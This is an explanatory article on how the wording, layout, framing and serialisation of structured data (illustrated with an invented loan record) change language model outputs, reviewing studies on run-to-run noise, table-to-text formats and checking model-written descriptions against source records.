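# Sensitivity of language model outputs to input wording, format and the serialisation of structured data

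## How the form of an input can change a model's answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People give these models a set of facts and ask for a judgement, such as whether a bank should grant a loan, how urgent a patient's case is, or which of two people behaved badly. The answer depends on the facts, but also on how somebody wrote them down. Researchers call this second dependence prompt sensitivity. The prompt is all the text that a model receives for one answer, including the instructions, data, question and any worked examples. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which surveys earlier tests, reports a gap of more than 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

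Take an invented loan applicant. The bank holds a structured record, that is, named fields with values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Age | 34 |
| Monthly income | 2,900 |
| Amount requested | 8,000 |
| Term | 24 months |
| Purpose | car |
| Missed payments | 1 |
| Savings | not recorded |

To get a model's opinion on this person, a loan officer has to turn the table into text, arrange it alongside instructions, phrase a question and choose how to frame it. The record does not determine any of these choices, and each can change the model's answer.

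### From text to answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and some tokens have no meaning of their own (*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, 2025). Models can split the same word differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole (Qin, Wang and colleagues, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, 2026).

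The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers, adds information about its position, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position draws on the positions to its left. The numbers at a given position after a given layer are its hidden state, and the hidden state at the last position has therefore taken in the whole prompt, commas included. A final step turns it into a score, or logit, for every token on the list. A formula called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

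p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method for choosing the next token, a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software in theory always takes the most likely token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next one. If the model writes an explanation before its verdict, an early difference in one word can affect everything after it.

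Suppose the officer asks for one word, APPROVE or DECLINE, and the model gives them probabilities of 52% and 48% (invented figures). At temperature zero, the officer sees only APPROVE, not how close the probabilities were. If a slightly different prompt lowers the log-odds of APPROVE by 0.1, its probability drops to 49.5% and the answer becomes DECLINE. For an applicant at 95%, the same change would lower the probability to 94.5%, and the answer would still be APPROVE. A flipped answer may therefore mean that the change of form had a large effect, or that the probability was already close to 50%.

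### Four kinds of change

| Kind | What varies | With the loan record |
|---|---|---|
| Serialisation | how the record becomes a run of text | "Age: 34" or "The applicant is 34 years old" |
| Layout | how the parts of the prompt sit on the page | the question before the record or after it; line breaks or commas |
| Wording | the phrasing of instructions and question | "Should the bank approve this loan?" or "Ought the bank to grant this loan?" |
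| Framing | the angle on the same facts | "missed one payment" or "made every payment but one" |

These categories overlap. Turning a list of fields into a paragraph requires choosing some words, and it also changes how the text looks on the page. The distinctions still help when something goes wrong, because they identify what to hold constant. If an experimenter rewrites the record as prose and also moves the question to the top, they can't tell what effect either change had on its own.

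Unlike the other changes to an input, framing gives a reason to expect answers to move in a particular direction. To measure this movement, *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) takes the share of cases in which a model gives some label under a prompt that stresses that label, and subtracts the share under a neutral prompt. A positive number means that the stress pulled answers towards the label. If answers change but as many go one way as the other, the model is sensitive to the prompt, but the frame has not pushed it in either direction. For the loan officer, undirected changes make individual decisions arbitrary, while a directed pull could shift decisions across the whole loan book in one direction.

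### When a change of form is also a change of meaning

A model should give a different answer when the facts differ. Prompt sensitivity is a fault only when the change is meaning-preserving, that is, when it alters the form of the input but not the facts or the correct answer.

Collapsing extra spaces and line breaks in a user's request, while keeping every word in order, gives a model no good reason to change its answer. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes only this edit in one of its variants, which are versions of a prompt that are supposed to ask the same thing. A different answer is justified when an edit changes the information in the input. If a clerk tidies "Savings: not recorded" into "Savings: 0", the applicant's savings go from unknown to none, and the bank should want a more cautious answer.

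It is disputed whether a model's answer should change when the narrator does, as when an applicant writes to a bank, "I missed one payment", and a clerk retells it as "The applicant missed one payment". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested such changes by having a model retell people's first-person accounts of their quarrels in the third person. Two reviewers checked 100 of the study's rewritten accounts, which included several kinds of rewrite, and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. If keeping the core conflict is the standard, a verdict that changes with the narrator is an error. But a first-person account is also testimony from an interested party, and a sensible reader allows for what the narrator may have left out. The clerk's version suggests that somebody has looked at the claim. On this view, the retelling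 removes a piece of evidence, so some change in the verdict is legitimate. The second view seems safer for a bank, which can avoid the difficulty by stating who supplied each fact.

Even plain paraphrases may differ slightly in meaning. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied LLM judges, language models that score or classify other text, and gave each judge the same item under two instructions. In one pair, the first instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second asks whether it is "accurate". The researchers checked that both instructions in each pair allow the same answers and that neither asks the inverted question. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew, one template (fixed text with gaps for the data) had reversed what the answers meant, making every judge they tested look more inconsistent than it was. They acknowledge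 that no independent person rated the pairs as equivalent, and that a judge might apply a slightly stricter standard under one phrasing.

### Proposed explanations

The mechanism above makes it possible for a comma or a synonym to change a model's answer, but knowing the mechanism is not enough to predict which changes will matter or how much.

One proposal is that a phrasing should work better if it is common in the text a model learned from. *Adam's Law* (2026) recommends choosing, among paraphrases with the same meaning, the one with the most frequent words, as scored by the geometric mean of the word frequencies. This score is crude because it ignores word order, so it gives a stock phrase and a jumble of the same words the same score, and because the frequencies may come from text the model never trained on.

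*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether familiar wording matters. It reworded only the correct option in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Accuracy rose by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and by about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. The models may have known some answers but failed to recognise them in unfamiliar wording. However, the experiment used the highest-scoring paraphrase of the correct option and left the wrong options unchanged. Picking the best of several paraphrases for the correct option alone would raise accuracy somewhat even if the paraphrases differed only by luck.

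*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) provides evidence against the familiarity explanation. It compares prompts with their closest match in FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Most of the paraphrased prompts that did well, scoring above 0.8 on their task, were no closer to that text than the originals were. Familiarity probably matters in some cases, but there is only weak support for using it to predict which of two loan prompts will work better.

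Another possible cause is a model's preference for particular answers. A model may favour YES over NO, or option A over option B, before it sees any applicant, and a change of template can strengthen or weaken that preference. Kim and colleagues list such label preferences among the influences identified by earlier research. Bellibatlu and colleagues encountered a related problem. Their withdrawn benchmark always put the better of two candidates first, so most judges scored as perfectly consistent, as would a judge that answered "A" every time. These preferences matter most for borderline applicants, where a small constant bias is enough to decide the outcome. They are also the easiest cause to address, since a user can estimate the preference and correct for it.

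A prompt may also contain cues about who is speaking and why. A missed payment described in tidy banking language suggests a professional, while the same fact written as "i missd 1 paymnt" suggests someone else. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva explain their narrator effect as such a cue, from which models infer a different social setting. Chen and colleagues cite *Prompt Privilege* (Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which expert-style prompts can get better answers than less literate versions of the same request. But unpolished text may also be less familiar to models, so this result could support the familiarity account too. A cue about the speaker would be the better explanation if a sloppy style made models consistently harsher on applicants, rather than just less accurate.

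#### The model as a function

These three proposals concern what it is about a phrasing that moves the answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask instead why the model's internal arithmetic lets it move. They treat the model as a function from hidden states to the log probability of the next token. Let h₀ be the hidden state that one prompt produces at some layer, h₁ the hidden state from a prompt with the same meaning, and y the answer token. A first-order Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a curve near a point by a straight line, then gives

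log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The left side is the change in the answer's log probability when the prompt changes. On the right, the gradient ∇ is how steeply that log probability responds to each number in the hidden state, and h₁ − h₀ is how far each number moved. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives approximately the change in log probability. Within this approximation, the change can be no larger than the length of the gradient times the length of h₁ − h₀, so rewording the prompt would have little effect on the answer if either length were close to zero.

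Liu and Chu ran 12 templates over 500 questions from each of several datasets, on 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the internal representations of two equivalent prompts started near zero and rose to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the product of distance and gradient from growing. They conclude that language models move equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they tested moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its depth. Typing errors usually separated prompts the most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. This fits the fact that a typo can break a word into different tokens.

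They also overwrote the hidden state for one prompt, partway through the computation, with the hidden state from an equivalent prompt, and measured how far the two answers still differed. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without the intervention, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through cut the gap to 1.66, and overwriting it three quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73, a factor of about 2.

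The algebra is sound as an approximation, but it explains less than Liu and Chu claim. A high upper bound on the change allows a large change but doesn't make one happen, and nothing in the account predicts whether "grant" will beat "approve" for the applicant with one missed payment. The contrast with the image classifier is also weak. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length one before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and part of its growth may only reflect hidden states getting longer from layer to layer. The overwriting test shows that the effect passes through the difference between hidden states, but copying one computation into another would be expected to make their results more similar. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation is reliable only for small changes and that they studied only a single next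 token.

Qin and colleagues offer a competing description based on how words act together. For two words, say "missed" and "payment", they take the model's score for the correct answer with both words present, subtract the score with only the first and the score with only the second, and add back the score with neither. The result is the interaction, the part of the score due to the combination. They computed interactions for every subset of the words in each question and its options, in 50 open models, under templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. When changing the template changed the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign. Most were also unstable when the answer stayed the same.

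That last finding is a reason not to treat an unchanged verdict as proof of a solid one. It is limited as an explanation, though, because any function can be broken down into interactions in this way, and algebra guarantees that the breakdown matches the model's output exactly. The comparisons between models are more useful. Larger models were steadier than smaller ones from the same series, almost all models with instruction training were steadier than their counterparts without it, and a single worked example in the prompt helped considerably.

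Explanations based on the model's inner computation describe how a difference between inputs spreads, and those based on familiarity, leanings and cues suggest where it starts. None of them can yet predict which rewording will change the answer in a given case, so the loan officer has to try the variants and compare the results.

### The noise floor

A model can give different outputs for the same input. Above temperature zero this is by design, because the software picks tokens at random. It also happens at temperature zero, because the rounding in long calculations can differ slightly between runs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes how such differences can propagate until a different token ranks highest. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts repeatedly at temperature zero and got distinct outputs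 in about 24% of runs from GPT-4o-mini and 9% from Llama 3.1 8B. With small changes of wording, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. She counted any difference in the text, so many of these outputs may have meant the same thing.

The noise floor is how often two runs of an identical prompt give different answers. If a model approves a loan applicant in 90% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A loan officer who rewords the question and gets a different answer therefore can't attribute the change to the wording without knowing the noise floor.

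Raw disagreement between wordings can be a very misleading measure of sensitivity, as results from Bellibatlu and colleagues show. They asked model judges to rate the coherence of summaries from one to five, repeating each instruction and also rewording it. Across two wordings, Llama 4 Scout gave the same rating 64% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 62%, so they look equally sensitive. But when the prompt was identical, Llama 4 Scout repeated its rating 97% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash only 67%. Rewording therefore reduced Llama 4 Scout's consistency by about a third, while the drop for DeepSeek V4 Flash was small enough to be chance. This doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Flash is robust to wording, because its ratings were already so inconsistent on identical prompts that rewording could reduce their consistency little further.

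An apparent effect of changing the input is sometimes no larger than the variation between repeated runs on the same input. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits to moral dilemmas, such as changing the weather, 7.5% of verdicts flipped across GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The same models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of unaltered dilemmas. Retelling the dilemmas from another point of view flipped far more verdicts than that, so variation between runs does not explain every effect.

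Comparing the effect of rewording with the variation between identical runs requires measuring both in the same units. Chen and colleagues gave three models 150 tasks that required a correctly formed call to a piece of software. Over ten identical runs at temperature zero, the outcome changed at least once on 0.7% of tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. They report that harmless rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as repetition. That multiple looks inflated, because the figure for repetition measures variation in the average score over all 150 tasks, while the figure for rewording measures differences on single tasks. Converted into shares, their results imply that the outcome differs between two wordings on roughly 0.3% to 4.4% of tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share is close to what repetition alone would give, but for the other two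 models rewording does seem to add some variation.

Average scores barely changed in any of these cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 80% and 82% under all four variants, but the tasks it got right changed. Similarly, a bank that checked only its overall approval rate could miss that the form of the input was changing which applicants it approved.

A model that answers one prompt consistently may still answer differently when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that some models chose nearly the same genes from a dataset on every run of one prompt, and just as consistently chose a substantially different set when the wording changed slightly. A loan officer who ran one prompt a hundred times and got a hundred approvals would know only how the model responds to that prompt.

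## Turning a structured record into text

Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2023), in *TabLLM*, describe serialisation as a function that takes the field names F and one record's values x and returns a string, serialize(F, x). The model then receives the pair (serialize(F, x), p), where p is the question. It has no access to the original table, so it can't take into account an applicant's missed payment that the string leaves out, or check an invented one against the record.

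### From fields to text

The loan officer first has to select the fields. The invented record has only seven, but a real bank's file may have hundreds, from the branch code to the applicant's sex. Dropping a field loses information, but any field left in can affect the model's output. Hegselmann and colleagues had T0, a 2021 language model, predict from US census records whether people earned more than $50,000. They then fitted a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the fields, to T0's predictions to see which values raised or lowered them. "Male" had a weight of +1.3 and "female" −1.3. A lender that may not lawfully consider sex should therefore leave it out of the text, which is safer than including it and telling the model to ignore it.

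A database may store the purpose of a loan as the code 3, which has to be looked up before the record can be put into words. If the lookup is wrong, the text will be fluent but false. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, include a model-written summary of a heart patient whose chest pain is "type 4, indicative of typical angina". They list the four categories as typical angina, atypical angina, non-anginal pain and asymptomatic. If the codes follow that order, type 4 means asymptomatic, and the summary reports a symptom the patient did not have.

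Even when an entry is looked up correctly, there can be several ways to word it. Hegselmann and colleagues tried seven sets of names for the medical conditions in a US insurer's claims data. "Seasonal allergic rhinitis" in the original became "Allergic rhinitis due to pollen" in another vocabulary, which adds a cause. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, simplified it to "Allergies", which omits both the nose and the season. The researchers measured T0's predictions by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Whether T0 was predicting death, surgery or a hospital stay, its AUC differed by no more than 0.02 across the seven sets, so the choice between correct names made little difference on average.

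Field names need attention because people write them for forms and databases. A name phrased as a question doesn't fit a sentence template, and one of the bank records in the same study contains the line "The has credit in default? is no." A short name can also omit details. "Missed payments: 1" leaves out which debt the applicant failed to pay and over what period. One missed payment in two months of borrowing is worse than one in ten years. The officer can write "missed payments in the last 12 months" only if she knows that the field covers that period.

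The loan record doesn't give a currency either, or show whether the monthly income is before or after tax. Somebody at the bank knows both and should add them. Rounding removes information. If the bank requires an income of 3,000, turning 2,900 into "about 3,000" could change the decision. The date of a money value may matter too, since the census records held 1994 dollars and T0 was trained on much later text. Hegselmann and colleagues multiplied the amounts by 1.79 to allow for inflation and found no change in performance, but this was a test of one model on one dataset.

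The fields also need an order. Reordering them loses no facts but changes the model's computation, because the model processes each position using only the text up to that point. Hegselmann and colleagues used one arbitrary order throughout, so their results cannot show whether another order would have worked better. Using the same order for every applicant at least prevents the order from favouring one applicant over another.

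Converting a record to text can easily turn a missing value into a stated fact. Suppose the savings cell is empty. Python represents an empty value as None, so a simple script that pastes the value into a line of text produces "Savings: None". To a reader, or a model asked to rewrite the line, this reads as a statement that the applicant has no savings. Other software fills the gap with 0, which has the same effect, or drops the line, which hides that the bank lacks the information.

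A missing value can still skew the prediction when the text shows that it is missing. In the census predictions, a missing native country had a weight of +1.6 towards a high income, the 15th highest of 106 features. In a regression trained on people's actual incomes, its weight was close to zero. T0 apparently associated a gap in the form with high income. If the officer knows why the value is missing, it helps to include the reason. A lender could reasonably respond differently to "The bank did not ask about savings" and "The applicant declined to give a figure for savings".

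Long histories may need shortening to fit a model's input limit. T0 could take in about 400 words, enough for roughly 40 entries from a patient's medical claims, so Hegselmann and colleagues compared ways of choosing the entries. For predicting death among patients over 70, each patient's most frequent conditions gave an AUC of 0.67 and the most recent conditions gave 0.65. The least frequent conditions and procedures gave 0.55, which was worse than the 0.59 from age, sex and race alone. Cutting a well-chosen list from about 40 entries to ten lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

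Current models accept far longer inputs, so length forces this choice less often. But the loan record is already a summary. "Missed payments: 1" reduces a repayment history to a single number and omits the date, the amount and whether the applicant paid the next day.

The last step is to join the parts into one string. Line breaks and full stops add little, but conjunctions can imply a judgement. "The applicant earns 2,900 a month and missed one payment" contains the same facts as "The applicant earns 2,900 a month but missed one payment", yet "but" presents the missed payment as a mark against the applicant. Pronouns can also add information. The record has no field for sex, so starting a sentence with "She earns" would add a detail that isn't in the record.

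### The loan record in four forms

The plainest rendering is a key-value list, with one field on each line:

```
Age: 34
Monthly income: 2,900
Amount requested: 8,000
Term: 24 months
Purpose: car
Missed payments: 1
Savings: not recorded
```

A fixed template puts each name and value into the same sentence, "The [name] is [value]":

```
The age is 34. The monthly income is 2,900. The amount requested
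is 8,000. The term is 24 months. The purpose is car. The missed
payments is 1. The savings is not recorded.
```

JSON is a notation that programs use to exchange data:

```
{
  "age": 34,
  "monthly_income": 2900,
  "amount_requested": 8000,
  "term_months": 24,
  "purpose": "car",
  "missed_payments": 1,
  "savings": null
}
```

The officer could also ask a model to describe the applicant in prose. This invented example has faults of the kind that such prose can contain:

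```
The applicant is a 34-year-old with a steady monthly income of
2,900 who would like to borrow 8,000 over 24 months to buy a car.
They have only one missed payment on their record, although they
have no savings to fall back on.
```

The list and the template sentences carry the same information, despite the sentences' clumsy grammar. The JSON version carries slightly less, because null doesn't show whether the bank failed to record the savings or the applicant has none. Writing "savings": "not recorded" would remove the ambiguity.

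The prose version reads best but is the least accurate. The record doesn't support "steady", since one monthly figure cannot show whether income varies. The purpose "car" might mean a repair. "No savings" says the applicant has none when the bank doesn't know, and "to fall back on" presents this as a reason to worry.

"Only one missed payment" is harder to object to, because the number is right. But "only" implies that one is fewer than a reader might have expected, which is a judgement about how much the payment matters. "Already has one missed payment" would suggest the opposite with the same number. The officer wants the second model to judge the payment as part of its task, but the first model has already partly done so while appearing to report the facts.

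### Nine serialisations compared

The study by Hegselmann and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of work. They took nine public datasets, each with between 4 and 20 fields per record, and asked a model to sort the records into classes. One dataset describes 1,000 people in Germany who applied for credit, each labelled a good or bad risk. Others cover census incomes, house prices, heart disease and end positions in a board game. The main model was T0 with 11 billion parameters. For yes-or-no questions, they scored "yes" by dividing its probability by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

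They tested T0 without any training examples, then after training it on increasing numbers of records with known answers. This training changed the model's parameters, unlike placing worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the AUC for eight of the nine serialisations, averaged over the nine datasets from the published result for each. They used the ninth, a shortened list, only on the insurer's long medical histories.

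| Serialisation | How the text is made | No examples | 8 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Template | "The [name] is [value]." | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| List Template | names and values in a list | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Text GPT-3 | GPT-3 rewrites the whole list as prose | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Text T0 | T0 writes a sentence for each pair of fields | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Table-To-Text | a small model writes a sentence for each field | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
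| List Only Values | the list without names | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| List Permuted Names | the list with names attached to the wrong values | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| List Permuted Values | the list with values swapped within each field | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

On the public datasets, template sentences did slightly better than the list when the model had no training examples, but this advantage was gone after eight examples. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that sentences were closer to the text T0 had learned from. Their medical data don't fit this explanation well, because there the list did better than sentences on all three tasks, by 0.05 to 0.07.

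For the last three rows, the researchers deliberately damaged the records to find out what the model relied on. Removing the column names or attaching them to the wrong values hurt performance a good deal at first, but hardly at all after 512 examples. The damage was the same in every record, so a model could learn that the number labelled "age" was really an income. With no training examples, swapping the values pushed the model's score below 0.5, worse than guessing, because it applied sensible prior knowledge to false facts and ranked people in the wrong order.

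Oddly, on the credit dataset the bare list of values scored 0.66 without examples, while both templates scored 0.53, hardly better than chance. The wording of the question may partly explain this. The question was "Does this person receive a credit?", but the label recorded whether the person was a good or bad risk. Field names could have helped the model answer the question as written without helping it predict the label. The dataset is also small, and scores varied by about 0.05 between random splits, so some caution is needed in interpreting the gap. Still, a lender can't assume that the serialisation with the best average score will be the best for loans.

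Model-written prose did worse than the templates on average, even after 512 examples. On the credit data, the score with that many examples was 0.63 for GPT-3's prose and 0.72 for template sentences. This is probably because the errors in the prose differed from record to record. A model can learn to allow for a column that is mislabelled in every record, but it can't recover a value that the prose sometimes omits.

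Hegselmann and colleagues print each model's description of a bank customer who was 69, retired and single, with no personal loan. The small table-to-text model's description included "an official loan of $500 million". T0's began with "a retired soldier shows off his tattoos". GPT-3's was far better, but it left out the month of the last contact and the 184 days since an earlier campaign. In the car dataset, where the task was to rate the decision to buy a car, GPT-3 added "this car is a good choice" to one description, which answers the question the classifier was supposed to answer.

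These writing models date from 2022 or earlier, and a current model would be unlikely to invent the soldier. The results still support using a template where one is good enough, because then no writing model can add or omit anything.

AUC depends only on how the model ranks applicants. A serialisation that lowered every applicant's score could leave the AUC unchanged and still turn many of the loan officer's borderline approvals into refusals. The near-tie between lists and sentences after training is therefore no evidence that both formats would lead to the same decision for each applicant.

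### Checking model-written prose against the record

An officer can check a template once and then rely on it for every applicant, but needs to check every description a model writes, because each one may contain a different mistake.

Fixing the facts before the model starts writing can prevent some of the errors. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) took this approach to produce long fictional case files about crime, medicine and finance, which test how well models reason over them. Ordinary code generates each event, with its time, the people involved and any evidence numbers. A language model then turns the events into prose one at a time. The model is told to include every listed fact and not to add specifics such as amounts, addresses or quoted speech, but it may choose the phrasing and tone.

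Software then compares the times in the prose with the originals and checks that the names, evidence numbers and main facts are present. If an entry fails, the model rewrites it with instructions about what to correct. Human reviewers examined 200 questions about the finished files and judged the narrative faithful for 90.0% of them. This suggests that the automatic checks missed some problems, but it doesn't give an error rate for individual entries, since one question can draw on many of them.

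Under one of Arya's rules, the model has to describe any unspecified detail in general terms, such as "the claimed location". That is harmless in a detective story, but the rule would need changing for a loan, because an applicant whose savings weren't recorded might be described as having "some savings". The officer should tell the model to write only "not recorded" for a missing detail.

#### Extracting the values again

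A second approach is to turn the prose back into a record and compare it with the original. Maliha and Kabir did this with 1,190 heart patients and 11 fields per patient. A model wrote a clinical note for each patient, and a checking step looked for omissions and contradictions and corrected them. A further request to a model extracted the values from the corrected note. Each note then received a score:

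consistency = (number of matching fields / total number of fields) × 100

On average, 94.61% of the fields in a note matched, but only 45.3% of the notes matched in every field. With 11 fields, one mismatch gives a score of 90.9% and two give 81.8%. The published figures correspond to 539 notes with no mismatch, 596 with one and 55 with two. If the errors had fallen at random, about 54% of notes would have had none and 34% exactly one. The actual shares were 45% and 50%, which makes it more likely that one field often went wrong. If so, fixing how that field is handled would help more than asking the model to be careful.

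A mismatch doesn't show which step failed, because the extractor is also a model and could have misread a correct note. Errors can also cancel out: if the writer turns code 4 into "typical angina" and the extractor turns "typical angina" back into code 4, the score is perfect even though the note is false. Using a lookup table written by a person, or an extractor that has not seen the writer's instructions, would make such matching errors less likely.

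Maliha and Kabir counted a number as correct if it was within 0.5 of the original. That margin is strict for cholesterol, which is around 200, but loose for ST depression, a measurement from a heart tracing that is usually no more than a few millimetres. A bank using the same margin would accept an interest rate of 5.4% in place of 5.0%. Each field needs its own margin, which should be zero for most fields in a loan record.

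Comparing fields also misses anything the writer adds outside them. The instructions for the sample note forbade additional medical assumptions, but the note calls a blood pressure of 138 "slightly elevated" and describes the patient's cholesterol as a risk factor for coronary artery disease, the condition the next model had to predict. A field comparison would miss these additions even if both numbers matched the record exactly. It would also miss the word "only" in "only one missed payment".

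#### Rejecting and regenerating

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested a stricter routine on explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program chooses the cards, and a language model explains the choice. Besides the prose, the model has to supply a list of its claims, with the evidence, names and numbers behind each one. Software then applies four tests, which Gupta calls gates:

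1. The evidence exists in the program's output.
2. The names are on a list of permitted names.
3. The numbers are on a list of permitted numbers.
4. The evidence is of the right type for the claim. A claim that a card's fee pays for itself, for example, must cite the break-even calculation.

Rejected claims go back to the model once, with the reasons, and the software removes any that fail again. The tests ran between March and May 2026 on 150 cases for each model.

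| Model | Claims rejected at first | Rejected after one repair | Accepted claims per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60, then 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29, then 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15, then 6.67 |

These rates count rejected claims, many of which may have been true. After the repair, at least 97% of each model's rejected claims had failed the fourth gate, often because the model had cited the wrong type of evidence. Before the repair, the third gate compared numbers as strings of characters, so it rejected 2400.0 where the permitted list had 2400.00. It recorded 388 number errors for GPT-4o-mini and 182 for Llama 3.3 70B, including correct amounts in the wrong format.

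Three people reviewed 25 of the claims. In four cases, all three accepted values that the software had rejected, mainly because of trailing zeros. For future work, Gupta proposes converting both strings to numbers before comparing them, which would remove this fault. In the loan record, 2,900 and 2900.00 should then match.

The software can also accept text it should reject. All three reviewers objected to one claim that had passed. The model had not declared a phrase in that claim, so the software never examined the phrase. The number gate always allows whole numbers from 0 to 3, so it would let through "savings of 0" or a second missed payment. It also checks whether a number is permitted somewhere, but not whether it is attached to the right field. If an applicant earned 2,900 and wanted to borrow 8,000, the text would still pass if the writer swapped the two amounts.

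After repair, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had fewer accepted claims per explanation than before, a loss the rejection rate doesn't measure. Part of the apparent gain in accuracy may therefore come from writing less. A loan record, unlike an explanation, can't safely lose a sentence, because deleting an incorrect one about the missed payment would leave the next model with an applicant who has apparently never missed one. When any field fails, the officer should reject the whole description and ask for a new one.

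Applied to the invented prose about the loan applicant, a comparison of fields would give these results:

| Field | Record | Extracted from the prose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 34 | match |
| Monthly income | 2,900 | 2,900 | match |
| Amount requested | 8,000 | 8,000 | match |
| Term | 24 months | 24 months | match |
| Purpose | car | buying a car | more specific than the record |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | match |
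| Savings | not recorded | none | contradiction |

The last row is enough to reject the description. But the comparison works only if the extractor can return "not recorded" as well as a number. An extractor that has to give a number would return 0 for both versions. "Steady" and "only" do not appear in the table. To catch them, a person or a second program has to check which field each phrase in the prose came from.

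If the second attempt also fails, the officer can use the template sentences instead. Gupta suggests a similar fallback for explanations in which no claim survives. After the repair, this happened in 24.7% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only seven fields to convert, the officer may as well use the template from the start.

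## Choosing between prose, lists and data notations

A list, a set of template sentences and a JSON object can all represent the loan record without adding or losing anything, so the officer needs another basis for choosing between them. The choice matters only if a model answers better from one form than from another, and that may depend on the task. Finding the number of missed payments, calculating what share of income the repayments would take and predicting whether the applicant will repay are quite different tasks.

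### Looking up values and calculating

Look-ups and sums have answers that software can check, which makes formats easy to compare. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, took temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs from 200 hospital patients, with between 1 and 50 sets of readings each. They wrote out the same readings in three ways:

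- as JSON-like records, one for each set of readings
- in a fixed template, which gives the time, age, sex and pain level in a sentence and then each vital sign with its name and unit
- in the style of clinical notes, using passages from real notes about other patients with the numbers replaced

The models had to look up single values, do calculations of one to three steps, find when a reading was highest or first crossed a threshold, and count the readings that met a condition. One calculation was mean arterial pressure, which is the lower blood pressure figure plus a third of the difference between the two figures. The 16 models ranged from ones with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5. One was tested both with and without its reasoning mode, making 17 set-ups. The table gives the average accuracy across all 17, calculated from the published result for each.

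| Task | JSON-like records | Fixed template | Note style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 96.6% | 95.8% | 88.2% |
| Calculate | 76.0% | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Find a highest, lowest or threshold reading | 54.9% | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Count readings that meet a condition | 48.7% | 50.8% | 39.1% |

The gap between JSON and the template is small on average but varies by model. Llama 3.1 8B counted correctly 16% of the time from JSON and 30% from the template, while GPT-5 did 2 points better from JSON when it had to find a particular reading. Notes gave worse results than the template in all 68 comparisons, which covered every set-up and task. Even GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 79.6% with the template to 62.2% with notes.

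The notes differed from the template in several ways, including being 2.7 times as long and keeping whatever the original doctor had written between measurements. To find out which differences caused the errors, Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature of the fixed template at a time on the counting task. Abbreviating the names of the vital signs and leaving out the units caused most of the errors, particularly in combination. Changing the separators or the order of the measurements made almost no difference. They explain that a full name and a unit both help a model match a number to the right measurement, so the match is harder when both are missing. This gives the loan officer another reason to add the missing currency, and a reason not to shorten "Monthly income: 2,900" to "inc 2900".

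Bad data probably explains at most a minor part of the drop. When the researchers checked 100 of the rewritten outputs by hand, 96% were correct. GPT-5 still looked up 98.75% of values correctly from the notes, so at most about 1.25% of the values in those questions can have been wrong, too few to explain the average fall of 8 points on look-ups. Counts are more vulnerable, because at that error rate a set of 20 readings would include at least one wrong value 22% of the time (1 − 0.9875²⁰). However, an error changes the count only if it moves a reading across the threshold.

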